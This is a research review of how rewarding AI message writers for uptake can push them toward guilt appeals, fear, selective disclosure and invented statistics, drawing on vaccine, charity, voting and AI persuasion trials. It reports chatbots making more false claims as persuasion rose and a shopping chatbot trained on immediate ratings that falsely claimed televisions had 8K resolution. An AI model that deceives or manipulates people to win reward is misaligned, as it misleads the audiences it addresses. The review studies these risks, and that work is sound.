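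The developer can keep guilt appeals at their original share by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of each one. By the same mathematics, the penalty is exactly 5 points in the first example and 3.5 points in the uneven one, even though guilt does worse on average there. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind changes the trained model as little as possible. But how well it works is limited by how accurately the software labels guilt appeals.

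### Picking the best of twelve

A sender can get a similar effect without training the writer, by filtering its drafts. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with at least 12 candidate replies per turn. If each candidate independently has a 10 percent chance of being a guilt appeal, a batch of 12 has a 72 percent chance of containing at least one (1 minus 0.9 to the twelfth power). If the reward model always ranks guilt appeals first, 72 percent of the replies people see will be guilt appeals. The study's conversations averaged seven turns, so each would contain about five guilt appeals instead of fewer than one. If the reward model always ranks guilt appeals last, people will see one only when all 12 candidates are guilt appeals, which has a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening.

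Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) worked out the exact probabilities for this method in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their formula implies that picking the best of 12 drafts can make a message at most 12 times as common, so a fabrication that the model writes once in a thousand drafts can make up at most 1.2 percent of the messages people see. Reward training has no such limit, which makes a rare but very effective fabrication a bigger worry.

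### What the reward leaves out

In the flu campaign, a patient who gets vaccinated counts as 1 and everyone else counts as 0, whether they ignored the grandmother text or found it so offensive that they blocked the department's number. About two thirds of the patients in the reserved-dose trial did not get vaccinated, so a reward like this would not measure how a message affected most of the people who received it. The reward also does not depend on whether the message was true.

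Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine whose reward covers only some of them. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, everything the reward omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could give up a little more of it to gain something the reward counts. In their example of a system that recommends content, the total value to the designer rises at first and then falls, so a short pilot could look successful.

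The theorem fits some omissions better than others. A sentence about side effects takes up room in a short text, so it competes with content that raises uptake. But a true number takes up no more room than a false one, and whether accuracy reduces uptake depends on the audience. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also stops optimization before it reaches the extreme.

Rewarding an intermediate step as well as the goal can make things worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which even a small reward for reaching an intermediate step leads an agent to stay there and never go on to the goal. A flu chatbot rewarded for every patient reply as well as for vaccinations might earn the most reward by keeping patients talking.

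### Costs that arrive after the count

Charities can see one delayed harm of their appeals when people leave their mailing lists. Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, worked with a Danish charity that emailed about 17,000 past donors and sent half of them a reminder a week later. In the group without a reminder, 30 people gave and 186 unsubscribed, compared with 46 and 318 in the group that got one. The rise in donors could be chance, but the rise in unsubscriptions almost certainly isn't. A system rewarded for donations before the ten-day deadline would have learned to send the reminder.

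That might have been the right choice for the charity. Damgaard and Gravert estimate that each reminder still earned it about 18 cents after the loss of future gifts. But they put the cost to each person who didn't give, in annoyance, guilt and time, at $2.35. This figure depends on a model of why people unsubscribe, so it is much less certain than the counts. In the published version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) conclude that ignoring hidden costs overstates the effect on donors' welfare by a factor of ten. Measuring donations for longer would capture the lost gifts, but not the annoyance of people who stay on the list and don't give.

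People can also regret a choice only after they have given the rating used in training. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers who couldn't see the products' details. When the customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, until they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customers saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before rating, training produced a chatbot that admitted none of the options had 8K resolution. An immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can inflate. It has much less influence over a rating given after the television arrives.

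This remedy would be harder to use for vaccines or charity. A patient who doesn't catch flu can't tell whether the vaccine was responsible, and most donors never see what their money did. The sender would have to tell raters the outcome, using trial data, so the raters would depend on the sender's honesty.

Lost trust may take months to appear. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured people's growing tendency to ignore search ads, in studies that usually ran for about three months. After the test, Google showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A health department could copy the design by sending everyone the same plain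 reminder the following autumn and checking whether patients who had received the guilt text responded less.

### Steering a rational audience with the truth

So far the danger has come from messages that inflate fear, guilt or expectations. A classic result in economics shows that a sender can also steer people who make no mistakes, without lying to them.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, the judge knows how it works, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result in full. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 percent who are guilty.

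The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that half of those 60 are innocent.

A health department could do the same with an online risk quiz. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients are at high risk from flu, and patients get the shot only if they think they have at least a 50 percent chance of being at high risk. An accurate quiz gets 30 of them vaccinated. A less precise quiz, which puts all 30 high-risk patients and 30 of the others into one "elevated risk" group, gets 60 vaccinated. The department can state openly that only half the group is at high risk. An algorithm that chose between the quizzes by uptake would pick the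 less precise one.

This kind of steering can't change the judge's average belief about guilt, which stays at 30 percent across all defendants, because a rational audience allows for how the sender chose the evidence. A sender who texts patients only the best of five trial results can shift their average belief, because the patients don't know to allow for the four concealed results.

Real audiences also misjudge evidence, and *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several standard models of how they do so. In one, people give too little weight to how common something was to begin with. If the judge in the example raises the prior odds to the power of one half, the prosecutor can get at most about 76 convictions. If the judge instead underweights the new evidence to the same degree, the maximum is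 about 43.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the rules forbid the sender from lying. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turns the theory into a training signal that scores a model by how much better the audience's decision becomes for the sender, but the score has no rule against lying.

### When an uptake reward would favour honest evidence

Rewarding uptake can make messages more manipulative even if evidence persuades people better than guilt does, because honest evidence also competes with exaggerated evidence. Suppose the untrained model writes honest statistics 80 percent of the time, guilt appeals 19 percent and invented statistics 1 percent, and these get 33, 30 and 36 percent of patients vaccinated, respectively. With b at 0.02, training raises honest statistics to 90 percent of messages and cuts guilt appeals to 5 percent, but it also raises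 invented statistics to 5 percent. With b at 0.005, 83 percent of messages contain an invented statistic.

So exaggeration must stop giving false claims an advantage. That could happen if patients can check the numbers before they decide, or if the department checks every draft and throws out the false ones. A longer measuring period helps only if people discover the falsehood and respond in a way that affects the reward, for instance by ignoring next year's text.

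Removing false claims still leaves selective ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender does best with full disclosure when its payoff is convex in the audience's beliefs, meaning roughly that each further gain in confidence produces more uptake than the last. When the payoff is concave, so that each gain produces less, the sender does best by revealing nothing. The prosecutor's payoff is neither convex nor concave, because it jumps from 0 to 1 once the judge thinks guilt is as likely as innocence, and partial disclosure works best. Many decisions to vaccinate or donate probably have a threshold like the judge's, so a department that wants full disclosure may have to require it separately.

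The evidence also has to support the action. If patients underestimate a vaccine that would help them, accurate information can raise uptake. But a charity whose programme failed its trial could not raise more money by reporting the result honestly, and training on donations would push its appeals towards whatever else increased donations.

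## Trials of human-written health and civic messages

Trials on people can show whether fear, stories or social pressure get more uptake than evidence does. Researchers have run such trials with human-written messages for about seventy years. In the older experiments, volunteers typically read a message, then answered questions about their attitudes or plans. In more recent field trials, researchers have sent texts and letters to hundreds of thousands of people, then checked medical, pharmacy or voting records. Rather different messages worked best in the two kinds of trial.

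### Fear works best with a reason attached

Most of what we know about frightening messages comes from meta-analyses, which pool many experiments into one average effect. They usually report this effect as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total, comparing those who got a frightening message with those who got a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an average d of 0.29. With a d of 0.29, a random person who got the frightening message scores higher than a random person from the other group about 58 percent of the time.

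Fear-based messages worked better under some conditions. Those recommending a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for those recommending habits like exercise. Messages that depicted only how severe the harm would be had no reliable effect on behaviour, while those that also stressed the reader's own risk did. A photograph of a patient on a ventilator conveys severity, but the easiest way to stress a healthy thirty-year-old's own risk is to exaggerate it.

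Raising fear from moderate to high didn't help. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, the difference was −0.05, give or take about 0.3. An optimizer would therefore gain nothing, on average, by making a worrying message terrifying. But the samples varied a great deal, so a particular terrifying message might still work better than a worrying one.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, argue that a threat changes behaviour only when efficacy is high, meaning that people believe the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and then measured behaviour, and six qualified. In these, threat had an effect when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but not when it was low. They advise using threats only after a pilot has shown that the campaign raises efficacy. Otherwise, frightened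 people who see no way to protect themselves may manage their fear by avoiding or dismissing the message instead of dealing with the danger. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found the most defensive responses when strong fear was combined with low efficacy.

Six experiments are not many, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average. They did backfire badly in some individual samples, including one of 52 smokers from 1966 with a d of −1.57. Fear appeals that assured people the action would work, or that they could manage it, averaged a d of 0.43, and those without such a statement averaged 0.21. But people who receive a message without that assurance may already feel able to act, as most patients know how to get a flu shot. The two camps now agree that threats do little for people who doubt they can act, and mainly dispute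 whether threats backfire with them.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of reassurance in 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour. Fear appeals that told people the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people they could manage the action made no difference. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different experiments, since only one in their database varied the two kinds separately.

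If the pattern is real, the most useful sentence in a frightening flu text is the one saying that the vaccine prevents flu, which is a reason to have the shot. An optimizer would then combine evidence with fear rather than replace it, though a bold claim about protection might well do better than a careful one.

The results for vaccines are patchy. Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reviewed 54 experiments, most about COVID-19. Of the 38 that measured intentions, 18 found a significant increase, and four found a negligible effect or a drop. Fear raised intentions in 87.5 percent of the Chinese studies and a third of the American ones. Counting significant results is crude, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Many of the experiments also compared messages about the harms of skipping a vaccine with messages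 about the benefits of having it, which is a weaker contrast than fear against no fear. Nan (2026), in *Vaccine communication*, cites a meta-analysis of 32 vaccine studies that made this comparison, in which neither version had an overall advantage. Limbu and Huhmann list vaccination itself among the outcomes that researchers have neglected.

### Stories and statistics

*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) pooled experiments that compared statistics with personal stories, and analysed each outcome separately. Statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions, plausibly because statistics bear directly on what is true and deciding to act depends more on feeling. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) report a similar pattern for environmental messages in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*.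 Stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Statistics had a less consistent effect on attitudes, which was larger when the figures were local.

This split is hard to reconcile with O'Keefe's finding that messages rank in much the same order whether they are judged by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Some of the split may come from other differences between the experiments, if they didn't all measure the same outcomes. The differences are small, and stories and statistics are almost equally effective when all the outcomes are combined. Stories seem to do relatively better when readers face a severe threat to their own health, and statistics when the stakes are low or the problem affects someone else.

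The effect of a story alone also varies with the setting. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found that exposure to a story correlated at 0.17 with beliefs that agreed with it and at 0.19 with attitudes that did. For health messages specifically, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found a correlation of 0.063 across 25 studies, equivalent to a d of about 0.13. Audio and video stories had significant effects, but printed ones did not. The story of the local man's two weeks in hospital would reach patients as a text message, which is print, so training should encourage storytelling less in a system that writes text messages than in one that makes videos.

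Nan describes an experiment on HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, in which messages combining a story with statistics made people feel more at risk than either did alone. This is encouraging for a department that wants to be honest, because readers can learn from the statistic how common the case in the story is.

### When vaccine messages backfire

In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to a control group or to one of four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. One message explained that there is no evidence the vaccine causes autism. Another described the diseases, a third showed frightening photographs of children who had them, and the fourth told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles.

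None of the four messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The photographs increased the belief that vaccines cause autism. The story raised the share of parents who thought serious side effects were likely, from about 8 to 13 percent. Perhaps thinking about a sick child made other dangers to children more vivid, including imagined ones.

Giving the parents facts instead had mixed results. Correcting the claim that vaccines cause autism reduced belief in it, but among the parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, the correction also cut the predicted share who were very likely to vaccinate from 70 to 45 percent. These parents seem to have accepted the correction and found other reasons to object.

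A year later, Horne, Powell and colleagues (2015), in *Countering Antivaccination Attitudes*, tested a message that combined photographs, a mother's account and short warnings about the diseases. It improved attitudes to vaccines, whereas correcting the autism myth didn't. The two trials had different participants and measured different things, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. But they make it hard to predict what a frightening vaccine message will do without testing it on its intended audience. Rewarding an AI system for raising stated intentions to vaccinate would have favoured none of Nyhan and colleagues' four messages, while rewarding it for correcting the autism myth would have favoured the one that made the most sceptical parents less willing to vaccinate.

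### Reminders do much of the work

Fear and stories play a smaller part in the largest trials that measured vaccination. *A megastudy of text-based nudges* (Milkman, Patel and colleagues, 2021) tested 19 sets of text messages on 47,306 patients with an upcoming doctor's appointment. On average, the texts increased flu vaccinations by 5 percent, or about two percentage points. The most effective set reminded patients twice that a shot was reserved for them. Messages did better when they resembled what patients expect to hear from a doctor's office, and worse when they were surprising, casual or interactive. On these results, training an AI for uptake would have made its messages more formal and predictable.

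In the Walmart trial, text messages raised uptake by an average of 2.0 percentage points compared with sending nothing (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022, *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges*). The repeated "waiting for you" text did best, which neither experts nor laypeople had predicted.

Much of the gain in such trials comes from sending any reminder at all. In the Los Angeles trial by Dai and colleagues, a first text reminder raised COVID-19 vaccination by about 3.6 percentage points over no reminder, while the "claim your dose" wording added 1.1. Nan describes the effects of such nudges as modest but reliable, and notes that in some places the main barrier to vaccination is poor access, not reluctance. A reminder suits people who already intend to get the shot but haven't got round to it, since it doesn't have to change their minds.

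It also follows that reminders should fail once the people willing to be vaccinated have had their shots. In *Evidence from a statewide vaccination RCT shows the limits of nudges*, Rabb, Swindal and colleagues (2022) report texting Rhode Island residents who were still unvaccinated after COVID-19 vaccines had become widely available. The texts had no detectable effect, with or without ownership wording.

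Ownership wording has held up fairly well elsewhere. Buttenheim and colleagues' estimate for flu shots was positive but too imprecise to be conclusive. In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that both reminders and ownership wording increased uptake of COVID-19 boosters. They also tested messages that had done well in surveys of intentions or that experts and laypeople had favoured, including some that addressed misconceptions. These had no detectable benefit over a simple reminder.

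So a non-rational appeal did better in the health records, but it was about as mild as such an appeal can be, at least if the clinic really had a dose for the patient.

### Showing neighbours who voted

Social pressure has produced much larger effects on voting. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 180,000 households to receive one of four letters or no letter before Michigan's August 2006 primary. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty. The second added that researchers would be studying who voted. The third included a chart showing whether household members had voted in earlier elections, and the fourth added the neighbours' records. Both promised an updated chart after the election.

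| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Civic duty | 31.5% |
| Researchers are watching | 32.2% |
| The household's own record | 34.5% |
| The neighbours' records too | 37.8% |

The neighbours letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points over no letter, and by 6.3 over the appeal to civic duty. The chart was accurate and came from public records, and the letter's purpose was clear, so it isn't hidden influence and induces no obvious false belief. But it works through the prospect of embarrassment, so philosophers who count non-coercive pressure as manipulation have the best case for calling it manipulative.

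A 6.3-point advantage has a large effect in the formula from the previous section. If one in ten of a model's letters listed the neighbours' records and the rest appealed to civic duty, training with b at 0.02 would raise the share listing the records to about 72 percent.

The turnout figures don't measure how people felt about the letter. Green and Gerber warn in their campaign handbook, *Get Out the Vote*, that shaming letters bring angry phone calls. In 2016 Ted Cruz's presidential campaign sent Iowans a mailing headed "Voting Violation", which graded them and their neighbours on how often they voted. Iowa's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, publicly condemned the mailing, and *The New Yorker* reported that the scores appeared to be made up.

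Gentler pressure can work too. *Thank You for Voting* (Panagopoulos, 2011) found that thanking people for voting in the past raised turnout by roughly two to three percentage points. A campaign that chose its message only by the votes it gained would pick the neighbours letter, but it might choose thanks if it also took complaints into account.

### Why the published effects are too large

An optimizer responds to the effects that messages have on its own audience, and these are likely to be smaller than published effects because journals favor striking results. Suppose a new wording raises a vaccination rate from 30 to 31 percent, and researchers test it on 500 people per group. Chance will often shift the measured difference by three points either way, so only a gain of nearly six points would be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant gains, every published estimate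 will be at least five times too large.

Adjusting for publication bias can greatly reduce the estimated effect of nudges. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average d of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* and got 0.04. By a standard conversion that Bigsby and Albarracín also use, a d of 0.43 would raise a vaccination rate of 30 percent to 48 percent, while a d of 0.04 would raise it to about 31.5 percent. The adjusted figure depends on a statistical model of which studies are missing, and some nudges could work well even if the average effect is near zero.

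In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points. The average was 8.7 points in a comparable set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. The 1.4-point average is close to what Maier and colleagues' figure implies, though some of that agreement must be coincidence, since the two analyses cover different kinds of nudge.

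Research on fear appeals seems less affected by selective publication. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that small studies with weak results were missing, and Bigsby and Albarracín's average barely changed when they adjusted for selective publication. But a d of 0.29 would raise vaccination from 30 to 42 percent, far more than the texts in the megastudies achieved. In about four-fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message, and the outcome was often an attitude or an intention. It is easier for a message to change someone's attitude that day than to get them to a clinic the following week.

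The results of even a sound field trial may not carry over to another setting. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2017), in *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout*, studied a mailing to voters in 17 states before the 2014 elections. Each letter compared the recipient's voting record with that of a typical voter in the state. The mailing raised turnout by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the own-record letter in Michigan. The Michigan primary was a low-profile election, in which many habitual voters stay at home, so a letter can bring more people to the polls. Even if the whole 0.7 points were an advantage over other letters, the formula would raise a 10 percent share only to about 14 percent.

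Publication bias doesn't directly affect an optimizer, because its data include the messages that failed. But testing many messages on few people causes a similar problem. If a department sent 22 equally good texts to 500 patients each, the best would appear to beat the average by about four percentage points by chance. The system would then favour that text even though it was no better than the others. This would change its mix of appeals, but in no particular direction, so it wouldn't make the messages systematically more manipulative.

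### What each measure of success would favour

If the department rewarded changes in belief, these trials suggest that the text with the trial results would do slightly better than the patient's story. Rewarding stated intentions would favour the story, or the frightening image with a line about how well the vaccine works. Rewarding vaccinations would favour the reserved-dose text, sent twice. A campaign that rewarded turnout would favour the list of neighbours, at least in quiet elections. The evidence is strongest for reminders, which were tested in very large trials that counted vaccinations, and weakest for stories, because the differences are small and printed stories do poorly.

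Honest warnings about side effects could score worse on all the health measures if the department measured the results too soon. According to the research Nan reviews, openness about a vaccine's risks can temporarily reduce acceptance but strengthens trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance doesn't increase acceptance and may erode trust.

The trials provide little evidence about the invented 97 percent, because researchers can't ethically send patients a false statistic to see whether it works. One experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data comes close. In 1974, Smart and Fejer gave people strongly or mildly frightening messages about drugs. For marijuana, the stronger warnings made almost no difference to intentions, with a d of −0.05 among people who didn't use it and −0.17 among those who did. For a drug that didn't exist, the d was 1.66. That result comes from only 194 people,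 but it is worrying because the effect was probably large for a reason that could also apply to an invented vaccine statistic. Nobody had any experience of the fictional drug to weigh against the warning, and few patients could check the statistic.

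## Trials of AI conversations that try to change political opinions

A flu text has room for perhaps one statistic, while a chatbot can supply twenty-five in ten minutes. In the largest political trials, facts worked best. If the same is true in conversations about health, rewarding a chatbot for uptake would push it towards evidence rather than manipulation. But when the political chatbots made more claims, a larger share tended to be false.

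### Facts compared with stories and moral appeals

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The 707 positions covered left and right about equally. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

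The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. The others were to use facts and evidence, tell stories, show that other people agree, tie the position to the person's own moral values ("moral reframing"), draw out the person's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"), use techniques from debates in Parliament, or choose freely among all of these.

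The basic instruction moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the information instruction moved it by 10.6. No other instruction beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points, so storytelling trailed information by at least 0.9 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Suppose a model argues from facts in 10 percent of its conversations and follows the basic instruction in the rest. With opinion scored from 0 to 1 and b at 0.02, the formula for reward training would raise the share of conversations in which it argues from facts to about 26 percent.

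This ranking agrees with the older experiments on human-written messages, in which statistics affected attitudes slightly more than stories did, while stories affected intentions more. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes, so their ranking might not hold for a system rewarded for vaccinations or votes.

Chatbots may also be poor at some of the other strategies. The storytelling instruction asked for personal experiences, which a language model doesn't have, and everyone in the trial knew they were talking to an AI, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that stories and deep canvassing might work better when people use them.

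A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers' opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinions by 2.9 points more. In smaller American experiments, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). Tailoring also had little effect in the British trials, where giving the chatbot information about the person added about 0.4 points. A chatbot that answers questions about the flu shot would therefore probably persuade more people than a leaflet by the same model, if they were willing to spend nine minutes with it. Participants in these trials were paid, so other people may be less willing.

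### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage of facts to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They had GPT-4o count the claims in 91,000 conversations, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across the eight instructions, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. Density accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the differences in persuasion among all the conditions tested.

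They randomized the instructions, though, not the number of claims. An instruction to supply evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or stick more closely to the question, so a claim itself may add less than 0.3 points. They also compared only eight instructions, so although the estimated correlation between density and persuasion is 0.77, the data are compatible with anything from 0.09 to 0.99.

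The trial came closest to training for uptake when it used a reward model to choose among the chatbot's candidate replies. In open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points from a base of 7.3, cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. An extra claim may persuade more in a model that makes few of them, but the reward model was probably also selecting for something else, such as better arguments, a warmer tone or more pressure. The main analysis doesn't report how often the selected replies used guilt, fear or stories, so we can't tell from it whether the mix of appeals changed.

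The setup limited such drift anyway, because all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same instruction. If the chatbot was instructed to tell stories, the reward model could pick the best story but couldn't switch to statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a reward model free to choose across strategies would make the chatbot more persuasive.

### Why accuracy fell

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information instruction, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. People therefore received about twice as many true claims under the information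 instruction, and more than four times as many false ones.

To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers used machine learning to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of model, instruction, training and personalization. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, and nearly seven of those (30 percent) were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

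More persuasion didn't always go with less accuracy:

| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Large open model told to fabricate, instead of only to inform | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

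The imitation row covers open models that the researchers trained on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. These models became more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive. The result is encouraging because it means that learning from successful persuasion doesn't have to make a model less truthful.

Hackenburg and colleagues found two signs that false claims accompanied the extra persuasion but didn't cause it. In the fabrication test in the last row, telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Across all the trial's conditions, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

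The fabrication test is weak because the instruction barely changed how much the model made up. The comparison across conditions is more informative, but it shows only that replacing a true claim with a false one doesn't increase persuasion. Adding a false claim could still persuade people as much as adding a true one.

David Rand, who worked on the trials, thinks the chatbots use weaker facts because anyone who needs enough facts will "run out of good ones", as he says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the trials, offers the same idea as one possible explanation. It fits the information instruction well but the reward model less well, since the reward model added one claim per conversation, which shouldn't exhaust a model's supply of facts.

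If Rand is right, the damage depends on how much evidence supports the chatbot's case. A chatbot promoting a vaccine backed by many good trials has plenty of true things to say, but one promoting a charity whose programme failed its trial has fewer. In neither case would a reward for uptake discourage the chatbot from making more claims once it runs out of true ones.

### Elections, with and without facts

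Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar trials before three national elections. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates, chosen at random, and then rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the researchers instructed some of the chatbots not to use facts.

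| Election | Participants | Gap between opposing chatbots (points) | Gap without facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Each figure is the difference between people who talked to opposing chatbots, so the effect of a single chatbot is smaller. The chatbots had more effect on voters who initially opposed their side than on existing supporters. In the American trial, about a third of the change remained more than a month later.

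The American gap may be small because voters had already heard so much about Donald Trump and, to a lesser extent, Kamala Harris. Lin and colleagues found a much bigger gap on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for the measure were 22.7 points more favourable to it afterward than those whose chatbot argued against it. Similarly, in the old experiment, warnings about a fictional drug worked far better than warnings about marijuana. A chatbot's claims, true or false, would probably move people more on a newly approved vaccine than on the flu shot.

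Telling the chatbots not to use facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. But the instruction also banned rationality, critical thinking, counterevidence and any strategy based on reasons. One referee called it "extremely lobotomizing" in the published peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The researchers explain in the same file that the chatbots mostly told stories instead. One sample reply compares the Canadian candidate Mark Carney to a seasoned ship's captain and then to a skilled gardener. The trial shows that facts and reasons together persuade better than replies like this, but not that they would persuade better than a true story about a real patient or a well-aimed guilt appeal.

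In the Canadian trial, chatbots barred from using facts still made some claims, and these scored about five points lower for accuracy, on a 100-point scale, than the claims of chatbots free to use facts. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims. The gap was 22.5 points in the American trial, even though the instructions asked for a fact-based approach. Twelve other language models showed a similar gap on the same task.

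Lin and colleagues also had two language models label the strategies in each conversation from a list of 27. Politeness and evidence were the most common. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. But as referees of the study, Vargiu and Nai had pointed out that the chatbots were instructed to be respectful and fact-based. The frequency of facts is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot would have chosen by itself, and the link between strategies and success is only a correlation.

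The American chatbots' second task was to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's, for example by arguing that one vote makes no difference. The encouragement raised people's stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, but the discouragement had no detectable effect.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

Chatbots can produce facts much faster than people, and a later set of trials tested whether this explains their success. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had British adults discuss one of ten policy positions by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The AI models followed the information instruction. The humans included ordinary online workers, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had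 helped choose the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

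The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The coaching made them write longer messages with more claims, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much, which suggests that the limits mainly reduced the information the AI gave rather than its rapport with people.

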